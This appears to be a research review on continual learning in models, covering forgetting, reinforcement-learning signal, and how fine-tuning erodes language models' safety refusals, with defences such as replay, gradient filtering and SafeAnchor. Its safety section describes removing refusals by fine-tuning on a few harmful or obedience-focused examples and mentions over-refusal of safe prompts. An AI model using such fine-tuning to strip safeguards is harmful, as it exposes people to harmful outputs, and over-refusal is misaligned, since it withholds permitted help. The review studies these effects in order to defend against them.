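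Weaker learning may explain part of this effect. In half of the cases where forgetting fell, average accuracy fell too. Chen and Zhou note that unusual styles make later tasks harder to learn at first, which leaves less to forget. But forgetting also fell when measured on the first task alone. They argue that tasks with different styles occupy more separate parts of the feature space and so interfere less.

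Another possible reason is that the style reveals the task. If only the third task's images look like oil paintings, the classifier can use the brushwork to rule out every class from the other tasks. The test images had the same styles as the training images, so the experiment cannot exclude this explanation. A deployed model might receive images of the same object in several styles, and style would then no longer indicate the task.

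L2P was the exception. On CIFAR-100, its forgetting rose from 4.4 to 13.5 points, and its accuracy fell from 91.4 to 61.4 per cent. L2P depends on frozen features, and the researchers suggest that its prompts fit the unusual images too closely. Differences between successive tasks can therefore help a trainable network keep them apart, but a method that cannot change its features does worse when the tasks are far from the pre-training data.

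### Why reinforcement learning needs some early success

Generative models can usually change far more than a frozen classifier, but on-policy reinforcement learning can still fail to teach them unfamiliar tasks. The model learns from its own attempts, so it can learn from a reward for success only if an attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$.

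| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 64 attempts | Attempts needed for a 96% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 64 |
| 1% | 47% | about 330 |
| 0.1% | 6% | about 3,300 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | about 33,000 |

An average success rate does not show how many problems a model cannot solve at all. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, about 4 per cent of problems will remain unsolved after 64 attempts at each. If it has a 10 per cent chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, the average is still 5 per cent, but half the problems will remain unsolved however many attempts it makes.

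In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, a problem without any success contributes nothing to learning. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same problem and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives a simple version of this comparison, called the advantage:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

Leaving aside a limit on the size of each update and any penalty for moving away from the original model, the gradient is

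$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i),$$

where $\pi(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y_i$. If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is 0.875 and each wrong answer has −0.125, so training makes the right answer more likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward and the average are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the gradient disappears. Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the spread of the rewards, but rescaling a zero leaves it at zero. The gradient also disappears if every answer is right, which is harmless because the model can already solve the problem.

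*AMDKernelVault* (2026), a project that trains models to write fast programs for AMD's graphics processors, calculates that with a success rate of 6 per cent, $0.94^8 \approx 61$ per cent of groups of eight contain no success. A group with one success does provide a signal, but a noisy one. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that the update then depends on a single successful answer, including any features that had nothing to do with why it worked.

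All-or-nothing rewards also discard information about failures. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) examines eight failed attempts at one problem. Four reached the length limit without running any code, a fifth reached it after a single failed call, and three submitted an algorithm with the wrong structure. GRPO gives all eight an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. The paper proposes using information from the failures to guide a teacher version of the model, and training the model to match that teacher.

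Other remedies raise the success rate before or during reinforcement learning. In *AMDKernelVault*, supervised fine-tuning raised success from 4.9 to 10.3 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 33.2 per cent. *Max Out GRPO Signal* puts the beginning of a known solution into the prompt and adjusts how much of the solution it includes until the model can sometimes finish the rest. On the paper's set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 per cent within 16 attempts. Both remedies need example solutions, which may not exist for a new task.

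Even with more searching, a model still needs a useful starting point. *Improving Pre-Trained Vision-Language-Action Policies with Model-Based Search* (2025) describes a robot that uses a model of its environment to search for successful actions. On LIBERO's grocery tasks, search raised a weak policy's success rate from 6 to 73 per cent. An earlier version of the policy failed completely without search, and it also failed with search in the time allowed.

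### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only builds on answers that the model already produces, it might make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Yue and colleagues (2025) provided the best-known evidence for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Reinforcement learning often improved pass@1, but the original model matched or overtook the trained one when both had many attempts.

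For example, suppose the original model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, so its pass@1 is 5 per cent and its pass@256 is almost 100 per cent. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90 per cent and lowers it on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent but pass@256 falls to 50 per cent. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but the original does better with 256 attempts because it can solve both problems.

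*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that ordinary training does not extend what a model can solve, but attributes this to the lack of a training signal on hard problems. It argues that training with a curriculum can extend what the model can solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving smaller skills that the model then combines.

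This is plausible because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. If a task needs ten steps and the model gets each right 30 per cent of the time, it completes all ten about once in 170,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90 per cent, it completes the task 35 per cent of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at the individual steps, but success on the whole task has gone from practically impossible to fairly common, so part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability.

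*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) offers more direct evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning never extends what a model can do. It describes DELTA, a set of artificial programming problems that includes families the original models failed to solve even with many attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning earned almost no reward for a long time, then suddenly reached almost perfect accuracy on such families.

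However, a model can score zero on pass@$k$ and still have a small chance of solving the task. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. A long training run makes far more attempts than that, so reinforcement learning may have found and amplified successes that were too rare for the first test to detect. For practical purposes, this would still be a new ability.

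*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what training changes. Reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Wherever the original and trained models' top-ranked next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's token. Otherwise, the original model generated the text. About 4 per cent of the tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy rose to 18.4 per cent, which is 90.5 per cent of the gain from full training.

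The original model could therefore generate most of the text once the trained model had chosen a few tokens. Some of these choices had little to do with mathematics. Making the original model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35 per cent of the gain on its own. Later choices contributed more. When the researchers kept this opening but used the original model's preferred token wherever the two models later differed, accuracy reached only 14.7 per cent.

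To test whether training merely sharpens the original distribution, they also sampled from the original model in a way that strongly favours answers to which it already assigned a high probability. This gave no consistent improvement on AIME, but that result is not conclusive, because the sampling also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent. On the easier MATH-500 problems, it raised accuracy from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent after reinforcement learning.

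With 256 attempts per problem, the combination of the two models solved 67.5 per cent of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model alone. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions a model tries. Most of the gain on AIME came from better decisions in solutions that the original model could largely carry out, but DELTA shows that training can also teach a model to do tasks it previously appeared unable to do. Competition mathematics is well represented on the web, though, so the AIME results provide little evidence about subjects that are missing from the pre-training data.

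### Learning facts that pre-training left out

A model can sometimes work out a proof from steps it knows, but training has to supply facts it cannot work out, such as the birthplace of a person it has never read about. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) found that supervised fine-tuning taught language models new facts much more slowly than facts that agreed with what they already knew. As the models learned the new facts, they also gave more false answers to questions about their existing knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites another 2024 analysis that suggests one reason. When a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it tends to imitate the answers it was trained to give to unfamiliar questions. Those answers were confident and specific, so the model may learn to state an answer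 whether or not it knows one.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) traces much of the problem to interference with existing facts, so some of these false answers are a form of forgetting. After learning that the invented city Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers replaced the city names with meaningless codes, learning many such facts caused no similar damage. The facts were equally new in both cases, but they did more harm when they resembled what the model had already stored. Chen and Zhou's visual styles also caused less interference when they differed more from earlier material.

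The same work compared ways to limit the harm. Freezing some of the model's parameters preserved old facts and let the model learn the question-answering task, but kept it from learning new facts. Freezing is therefore a good choice if the training is meant to teach only a format. Self-distillation, which uses the model's own outputs to keep it close to its earlier behaviour, preserved old facts and let the model learn new ones.

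### The cost of staying close to the original model

Robot experiments by Hu and colleagues show that protecting a policy against forgetting can reduce how much it learns. On LIBERO's grocery tasks, plain reinforcement learning raised success by 37.6 points. The gain was 28.4 points with lower learning rates for the pre-trained layers, 26.9 with elastic weight consolidation, and 20.9 when the researchers averaged new weights with old ones. Forgetting, measured by NBT, was 1.0 point without protection and between −1.6 and 0.8 with it. Protection therefore reduced the gain in success by 9 to 17 points and reduced forgetting by less than 3 points.

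Those policies could already do the grocery tasks more than half the time. Learning unfamiliar tasks may cause more forgetting, because to become reliable at them, a model has to give high probability to answers it used to give very rarely. A strong penalty on moving away from the original model makes such tasks harder to learn. Without any such limit, the model may lose what it knew, as the fully fine-tuned image classifiers did.

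How much new learning a model must give up to keep what it already knows depends on the method. DUCT learned more than a model with frozen features and still ended with higher accuracy across all domains. Self-distillation preserved old facts without preventing the model from learning new ones. But DUCT needs labelled images from every new domain, and self-distillation needs a model that can already use the examples it sees well. Koh and colleagues found that small models often cannot do this.

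## Whether safety behaviour survives adaptation

Language models usually receive safety training after pre-training has given them most of their abilities, and later fine-tuning can weaken the effects of that training. Similarly, a reinforcement learning agent that has learned to respect a safety limit may break it while learning a new task.

### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) prompted much of the research on this problem. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer for harm.

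Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples that had no toxic content but taught the models to put obedience first had a similar effect on both models tested. Someone has to write such examples on purpose, but ordinary instruction data, such as the public Alpaca and Dolly collections, also weakened the models' safety, though less.

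Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations for why adaptation can weaken safety behaviour. The model may forget its safety training, as it forgets other things. Or the new data may teach it to help with any request, which conflicts with caution when the request is harmful.

Safety training may also be easy to undo because it changes so little. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites evidence that it mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 98 per cent of the time and with a phrase such as "Here is" the other 2 per cent, and the opening determines whether it goes on to comply. Training on thousands of mathematics solutions, which have nothing to do with harm and never open with a refusal, might raise the share of compliant openings to 40 per cent. The model would then answer harmful requests 20 times as often.

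### How much safety behaviour the models lose

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) studied the shortest possible sequence, safety training followed by one new task. They trained base models on 10,000 prompts. Half were harmful prompts paired with refusals, and half were harmless prompts that look harmful. They then used LoRA to train each model on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or Python programming.

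The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labels the model's answer unsafe. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the rate was 66.0 per cent after adaptation to mathematics and 46.4 per cent after programming, but only 6.2 per cent after film reviews.

Training on a longer sequence of tasks also weakened refusals. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three models on general instructions from Dolly, then school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. The attack success rate, averaged over the four stages, was 36.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B (up from 2.1 per cent at the start), 44.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B (up from 3.2 per cent) and 16.6 per cent for Qwen3-4B. These averages do not show how the rate changed from one stage to the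 next.

Guo and colleagues did report results for each stage. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code, and added finance and science in a longer experiment, with 5,000 examples per domain. The table gives a safety score out of 100 after each domain for ordinary LoRA and for SafeAnchor, their protective method.

| | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
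| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

A second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, fell from 88.7 to 39.2 after the first three domains with ordinary LoRA.

The safety score is the average of three percentages: refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness, and freedom from social bias. Losing every refusal would therefore lower the score by at most 33.3 points. Llama's score dropped by 47.8 points after three domains, so truthfulness, bias or both must have become much worse too. This is surprising because the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by only 1.3 points. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, a model's truthfulness differed by about 5 points at most between training methods, while its attack success rate differed by as much as 26. The stage-by-stage decline is therefore good evidence that some of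 this behaviour erodes, but it doesn't show how fast refusals disappear.

### Replaying safety examples

If a model forgets its safety training, replay should help, as it does with ordinary skills. Alssum and colleagues tested several methods from continual learning, and the most reliable was dark experience replay, or DER. It stores some safety prompts along with the logits that the safe model gave for them, which are its raw scores for each possible next token. During later training, it minimises

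$$L = L_{\text{new task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lVert f_\theta(x_k) - z_k\rVert^2,$$

where $x_k$ is a stored prompt with its refusal, $z_k$ the safe model's logits, $f_\theta(x_k)$ the current model's logits, and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. The logits tell the model how strongly to prefer each token, while an ordinary stored example gives only the correct one. The number of stored examples was 5 per cent of the new task's training set, or 250 for mathematics.

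The table compares DER with three other methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. A-GEM also stores safety examples, but it uses them to check each update and removes the part that would make the model worse on them. Learning without forgetting stores no safety data and instead keeps the model's internal representation of the new task's text close to the safe model's. All figures are percentages.

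| | Attack success, mathematics | Task score | Attack success, reviews | Task score | Attack success, code | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

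DER prevented almost all of the safety loss. Alssum and colleagues report that it lowered task performance by less than 2 points, but the drop in mathematics was 2.8. Elastic weight consolidation, which protects important weights without replaying any data, left the mathematics model unsafe and more than halved the programming score.

They also tested training data in which one example in ten was harmful, as might happen if users supply the data. After training on mathematics, attacks succeeded 76.7 per cent of the time with ordinary fine-tuning, 16.6 per cent with A-GEM and 2.3 per cent with DER. With three harmful examples in ten, the rate with DER was only 4.8 per cent. Learning without forgetting kept the rate at 2.7 per cent with one harmful example in ten, but it rose to 55.6 per cent with two in ten. The published results for this method on mathematics and film reviews are the same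 for clean data as for data with one harmful example in ten, which may be a reporting error.

DER can also make a model refuse safe prompts, a drawback that task scores don't measure. After mathematics training with one harmful example in ten, the DER model refused 14.4 per cent of a set of safe prompts, compared with 1.3 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0 per cent for learning without forgetting. These prompts are designed to look harmful, so refusals should be rarer in everyday use. Even so, a model can have a low attack success rate partly because it refuses too much.

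Guo and colleagues had much less success with a simple form of replay. They made safety examples a tenth of the training data in each domain, and the safety score still fell from 91.4 to 64.8. This may be because they didn't have Meta's safety training data and replayed examples from a public collection instead, whereas Alssum and colleagues had done the safety training themselves and could replay the same data. Another possible reason is that examples of refusals would do little to protect truthfulness or reduce bias, which make up two-thirds of the score.

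### Leaving out the most harmful examples

Bach and colleagues protect safety without any safety data, by choosing which examples of the new task to train on. They compute the size of each example's gradient, which measures how strongly the example would change the model's weights. From each batch, they discard examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch average. They then keep 20% of the batch, choosing the examples whose gradients are closest in size to the median of those that remain.

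| | Attack success, ordinary, % | Random sampling, % | Filtered, % | Average task score, ordinary | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 54.2 | 58.1 |

Choosing examples at random also reduced attack success, probably because the models trained on less data, but filtering reduced it much further. Limiting the size of each update while keeping all the examples lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B only to 31.2 per cent. The content of the examples therefore seems to matter more than the size of the updates.

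Filtering reduced Qwen3-4B's plasticity but raised its average task score, because the model forgot less of what it learned. Just after the mathematics stage, the filtered model scored 69.9 per cent in mathematics, compared with 76.6 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. It also learned less medicine. But at the end of the sequence it still scored 61.8 per cent in mathematics, while the ordinary model had dropped to 40.4 per cent. Filtering also made training take about one and a half times as long.

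To find out what the filter removes, Bach and colleagues examined 10,000 Dolly examples. The examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those near the median. Many of them asked the model to sort items into categories or to answer a question about a given passage. The safety-trained model normally writes longer answers, so it gives a short one a low probability. Koh and colleagues found that the distance between training answers and a model's own way of answering predicts the loss of general abilities. The same kind of distance seems to matter for refusals, and in both cases it can occur even when the subject is familiar.

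Bach and colleagues explain the damage by elasticity, the theory that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pre-trained behaviour because pre-training used far more data than safety training. Their measurements partly support this. After training on the Dolly examples with the largest gradients, Llama's KL divergence from the pre-trained model was 0.51, compared with 0.68 after training on examples near the median. Its divergence from the safety-trained model was 0.14, compared with 0.06. The large-gradient examples therefore moved Llama towards the pre-trained model, but it remained much closer to the safety-trained one.

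The filter could fail on an unfamiliar task. It compares each example only with others in the same batch, so if the model gives low probability to every answer, the examples near the median will also have large gradients. Bach and colleagues did not test this case. An absolute limit on gradient size would avoid the problem, but it might leave the model with almost nothing to learn from.

### Keeping updates away from safety directions

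SafeAnchor trains on all the data but restricts how it can change the model. Guo and colleagues start with 500 prompts, some harmful and paired with refusals, others harmless and paired with helpful answers. For each layer's LoRA weights $\delta$, they compute

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)}\nabla_\delta \log p(y\mid x)\;\nabla_\delta \log p(y\mid x)^\top .$$

$F$ estimates the Fisher information matrix for the model's safe answers. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small change to the LoRA weights affects those answers most. About eight directions per layer account for 90 per cent of the total sensitivity, although a typical layer has 131,072 LoRA weights.

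If the columns of $V$ are these directions and $g$ is the gradient from the new task, SafeAnchor replaces $g$ with

$$\tilde g = g - VV^\top g.$$

For example, with two weights, a safety direction of (1, 0) and a gradient of (3, 4), the restricted gradient is (0, 4), so training can still change the second weight but not the first. A-GEM removes part of the gradient only when the gradient conflicts with the stored safety examples, whereas SafeAnchor removes the component along the safety directions even when a step along them might do no harm.

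Strictly removing movement in the protected directions raised the final safety score from 43.6 to 79.6 but lowered the average score on the three domains from 62.7 to 58.3. Guo and colleagues therefore allowed some of this movement in layers that matter less to safety, which raised the domain score to 60.8. Oddly, the safety score also rose, to 82.4, despite the looser restriction.

SafeAnchor also uses a KL penalty to keep the model's answers to the safety prompts close to its earlier ones. After each domain, it tests the model on 200 other harmful requests and runs 200 steps of repair training if safety has fallen by more than 5 per cent. With all these protections, the final safety score was 85.2. The domain score rose from 38.2 before any training to 61.4, a gain about 95 per cent as large as ordinary LoRA's. When Guo and colleagues attached text designed to break refusals, the protected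 model still refused 78.4 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 31.2 per cent after ordinary LoRA.

The repair results do not fit the final safety score, which averages 85.2 after three domains. Guo and colleagues calculate the threshold for repair as 95 per cent of 91.4, or 86.8, and report that every repaired model ended above it, so no run should finish below 86.8. The two figures may come from different tests, but the repair test measures refusal rate, while 91.4 is the starting value of the combined safety score. The discrepancy doesn't affect the large advantage over ordinary LoRA, but it might affect small differences between versions of the method.

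### More domains or more distant ones

Guo and colleagues found that safety fell as the model learned more domains. With ordinary LoRA, the five successive drops were 13.1, 16.8, 17.9, 10.9 and 7.8 points. But each domain also added 5,000 training examples, so the drops might be due to the amount of training rather than the number of domains. Guo and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on 15,000 medical examples would lose as much safety as one trained on 5,000 each from medicine, law and code.

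The kind of task also matters. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, training on one new task raised attack success to between 6 and 66 per cent, depending on the task. Distance from the pre-training data probably doesn't explain the difference, since film reviews, school mathematics and Python are all common on the web. Film reviews did the least harm, although Bach and colleagues' findings suggest they should do the most, because the answers are very short labels. Perhaps such short answers provide too little text to change the model much. Or the model may sometimes answer a harmful request with "negative", which a judge would count as safe.

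Evidence on whether the order of tasks matters is mixed. Guo and colleagues tried all six orders of medicine, law and code, and ordinary LoRA's final score was always between 40.5 and 44.9. The two orders ending with medicine scored lowest, although the paper says that orders ending with code, whose gradients overlap most with the safety directions, tended to do slightly worse. The differences are small.

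Order seems to matter much more in Bach and colleagues' experiments. With random sampling, the success rate of attacks on Llama was 31.9 per cent in the original order and 7.8 per cent when medicine came before mathematics. If both figures are averages over the four stages, as in the main results, swapping two datasets cut the rate by about three-quarters.

None of the three studies measured how far the new data were from the pre-training data, or varied that distance while holding the number of domains constant, so they cannot separate the effect of more domains from the effect of more distant ones. To do so, researchers would have to vary only the subject's familiarity, keeping the amount of text and the answer format the same. They would also have to divide the same data into different numbers of stages, as Korte and colleagues did with their toy network. Every domain in these studies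 was probably familiar to the models, so the results may understate how much safety behaviour is lost when a model adapts to data unlike its pre-training data.

The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models reverted more strongly to pre-trained behaviour, so size alone may not protect refusals.

### When an agent's task changes but its safety rule does not

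In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) counted agents' safety violations throughout training. In one of their simulations, a robot arm learns to turn off a tap, press a button and close a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal. The arm must keep the mug upright in every task, and the severity of a violation at each moment is the mug's tilt in degrees.

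Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an established method for safe reinforcement learning, trains an agent to keep its expected cost below a limit. The agent's safety violations rose sharply when the task changed from the tap task to the button task, and again when the button task returned. Coursey and colleagues conclude that the agent forgot the safety rule when the reward changed.

The second rise is better evidence of forgetting, because by then the agent had already trained on the same task under the same rule. When the arm first tries to press the button, it has never had to reach past the mug, so it may tip the mug because its earlier caution doesn't carry over to the new movement. That would be a failure to generalise, which protecting old weights would not fix.

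Coursey and colleagues also built Safe EWC, which subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward and adds elastic weight consolidation. The table compares it with CPO, with a variant that adjusts its safety penalty automatically, and with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that ignores the safety cost.

| Robot-arm tasks | Success, % | Average total cost per task |
|---|---|---|
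| PPO | 89 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85 | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 14 | 25,014 |
| Automatic penalty (CPPO-PID) | 1 | 18,057 |

Violations did not rise under Safe EWC when the task changed. But the arm completed only 14 per cent of its tasks and may rarely have come near the mug, so this is weak evidence that it retained the rule. The violation scores also varied widely, and PPO's standard deviation was more than twice its mean.

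Safe EWC did better in a simulation of a running robot with a speed limit, in which the researchers removed and restored the robot's legs. Its average reward was 1,631, compared with 1,536 for CPO and 2,079 for PPO. It also forgot the least and had the lowest violation cost, at 393, compared with 496 for CPO and 7,368 for PPO. In this task, reward increases with speed and PPO earned some of its reward by breaking the limit, so Safe EWC's lower reward is not necessarily a failure to learn.

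Protecting old weights alone did not keep the agents safe. The runner's violation cost was 6,423 with elastic weight consolidation and no penalty for unsafe behaviour. Protecting weights more strongly if they had mattered when costs were low reduced this only to 6,294.

Adding the penalty to the training loss instead of the reward also gave 6,423. The penalty probably had no effect at all there, because every published figure is identical to the one for the version without a penalty. Once the robot has acted, the recorded cost is a fixed number, and adding a fixed number to the loss does not change its gradient. Subtracting the cost from the reward works because it changes which actions the algorithm makes more likely. Coursey and colleagues suspect instead that the penalty in the loss was too weak.

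### Certifying a region of safe policies

Penalties make unsafe behaviour less likely but do not rule it out. For very small problems, the method in *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) can prove that an agent will still act safely on its original task, however it later adapts to another. The paper tests the method on Frozen Lake, a grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes, and on a similar game where it collects apples and avoids poisoned ones. The second task moves the holes or the apples.

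SafeAdapt needs a policy that is already safe on the original task and a rule that marks any action that could lead directly to danger. The method uses this rule to list every state that has at least one unsafe action and to record which actions are safe there.

It then looks for a region around the policy's weights in which every possible policy is safe in all the listed states. Each weight $\theta_i$ may move by up to $\alpha_i$ in either direction, so the region is a box with one dimension for each weight. The method makes the box as large as possible by maximising $\sum_i \log \alpha_i$, provided that the total probability of the safe actions stays above a threshold in every listed state. If $M$ is the largest number of safe actions in any of these states, the threshold is

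$$\frac{M}{1+M}.$$

Suppose two of four actions are safe, so the threshold is 2/3. If the safe actions together have a probability above 2/3, at least one has more than 1/3. The unsafe actions together then have less than 1/3, so neither can be the most probable action. An agent that always takes its most probable action will therefore choose a safe one.

The box contains infinitely many policies, so SafeAdapt calculates with ranges instead of testing each policy. If a weight can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 and its input is 2, their product is between 1.8 and 2.2, and that range goes into the next step. The final step gives a lower limit on the probability of the safe actions. The ranges are often wider than necessary, so the box may leave out some safe policies, but it never includes an unsafe one.

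The agent then learns the new task with PPO. After each update, SafeAdapt moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge. If a weight began at 0.50 and can move by 0.02, an update to 0.57 becomes 0.52. Every policy training produces is therefore inside the box, and nobody has to retest it on the original task.

The next table shows the results after the policy has learned the second task, averaged over ten runs. The first column is the share of listed states in which the policy chooses a safe action.

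| | Safe choices, original task | Safe attempts, original task | Reward, original task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, ordinary PPO | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Apples, ordinary PPO | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Apples, elastic weight consolidation | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
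| Apples, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt kept the agent safe without lowering its reward on the new task. Ordinary PPO still chose safely in 88 per cent of the listed states but fell into a hole in nine attempts out of ten, which shows that a few unsafe choices can matter a great deal. In the apple game, the other methods also made some unsafe choices, but only in states that the agent did not reach. SafeAdapt's guarantee covers safety but not skill, and the agent's reward on the original apple task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with ordinary PPO.

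In further tests on larger lakes, SafeAdapt remained perfectly safe on the original task, but its performance on the new task fell slightly on the largest, eight-by-eight grid.

### Why the guarantee does not cover unfamiliar tasks

SafeAdapt's guarantee depends on a list of dangers in the original task. In the second Frozen Lake task, the holes are in different places, and the agent can fall into them while learning even if it stays inside the certified box. The agent's input also includes a marker for the current task, so the certificate covers only inputs that never occur in the second task.

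To extend the guarantee, someone would have to mark the dangers of the new task before training begins. An engineer who knows the new environment well may be able to do this, but often nobody knows all the dangers of an unfamiliar one. Even with a complete list, a policy certified for both tasks has to be inside both boxes, which may not overlap. A box may also contain no policy that can do the new task well.

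The guarantee also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. During training, PPO explores by sampling actions at random, so it will sometimes pick an unlikely one. The certificate therefore doesn't guarantee safe behaviour even on the original task if the agent keeps exploring there.

Both studies also trained small networks from scratch instead of adapting broadly pre-trained models. The inputs in Coursey and colleagues' simulations were lists of 17 to 105 numbers, and the basic Frozen Lake has 16 squares and four moves. The vision-language-action models in earlier experiments have billions of weights and process camera images. A broadly pre-trained robot might already be able to reach around a mug, which could reduce violations when its task changes, but neither study can show whether it would.

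SafeAdapt would be especially hard to apply to a language model. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ ten-token prompts, and no simple rule identifies every harmful answer. The ranges also grow wider with each layer, so in a deep network the certified box could become too small for the model to learn anything useful. SafeAnchor can handle a 7-billion-parameter model because it estimates the important directions from only 500 prompts, but for the same reason it can't guarantee that the model will refuse a harmful request outside that sample.

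## Agents that meet unfamiliar environments after deployment

Most of the tasks in the experiments so far were probably familiar to the models. If deployed agents also work mainly on familiar tasks, the low forgetting in many of those experiments is reassuring. But some researchers expect agents to regularly meet situations that no pre-training corpus contains.

### The case that unfamiliar tasks are normal

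The world keeps changing after training ends. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) assume in *CLaaS* that deployed language-model agents must adapt to distribution shift. Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026), in *Continual Learning Without Continual Training*, give two medical examples. A model trained at one hospital can fail at another because the scanners, imaging methods and patients differ, even though the diseases are the same. During the COVID-19 pandemic, chest X-ray models faced the new task of recognising a disease absent from their training data, while the scanners and patients were also changing.

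Each workplace also has details that nobody publishes, such as the column names in a company's database or the way a team likes its reports written. People learn these on the job, and even a larger web corpus wouldn't include them. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* argues that people become good at open-ended jobs through years of practice, and that agents have so far gained less from experience, although together they accumulate it much faster than any one person.

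The evidence that pre-trained models forget little may also come from tests that are too easy. *CLDyB* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the more data a model has trained on, the more likely it is to have already seen material from the test tasks. Scores on standard image benchmarks are now so high that methods differ only slightly. If pre-training data overlap with the tests, recent progress may come more from better pre-trained models than from better continual learning methods.

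Their remedy is to build a hard stream while the models are learning. They collected 26 datasets with about 2.5 million images in 2,403 categories. To make up a task, their procedure picks one class at random, then keeps adding the class whose average features are most similar to those already chosen, because the models should find these hard to tell apart. It tries out several such tasks, looking one task ahead, and searches for the one with the highest

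$$R = \text{average forgetting} - \text{average accuracy just after learning}.$$

Existing methods tend to do badly on the resulting sequences. High scores on fixed benchmarks therefore don't guarantee success on every stream, but a hard task isn't necessarily unfamiliar. A stream built to make models fail is also closer to a worst case than to what a deployed model would normally encounter.

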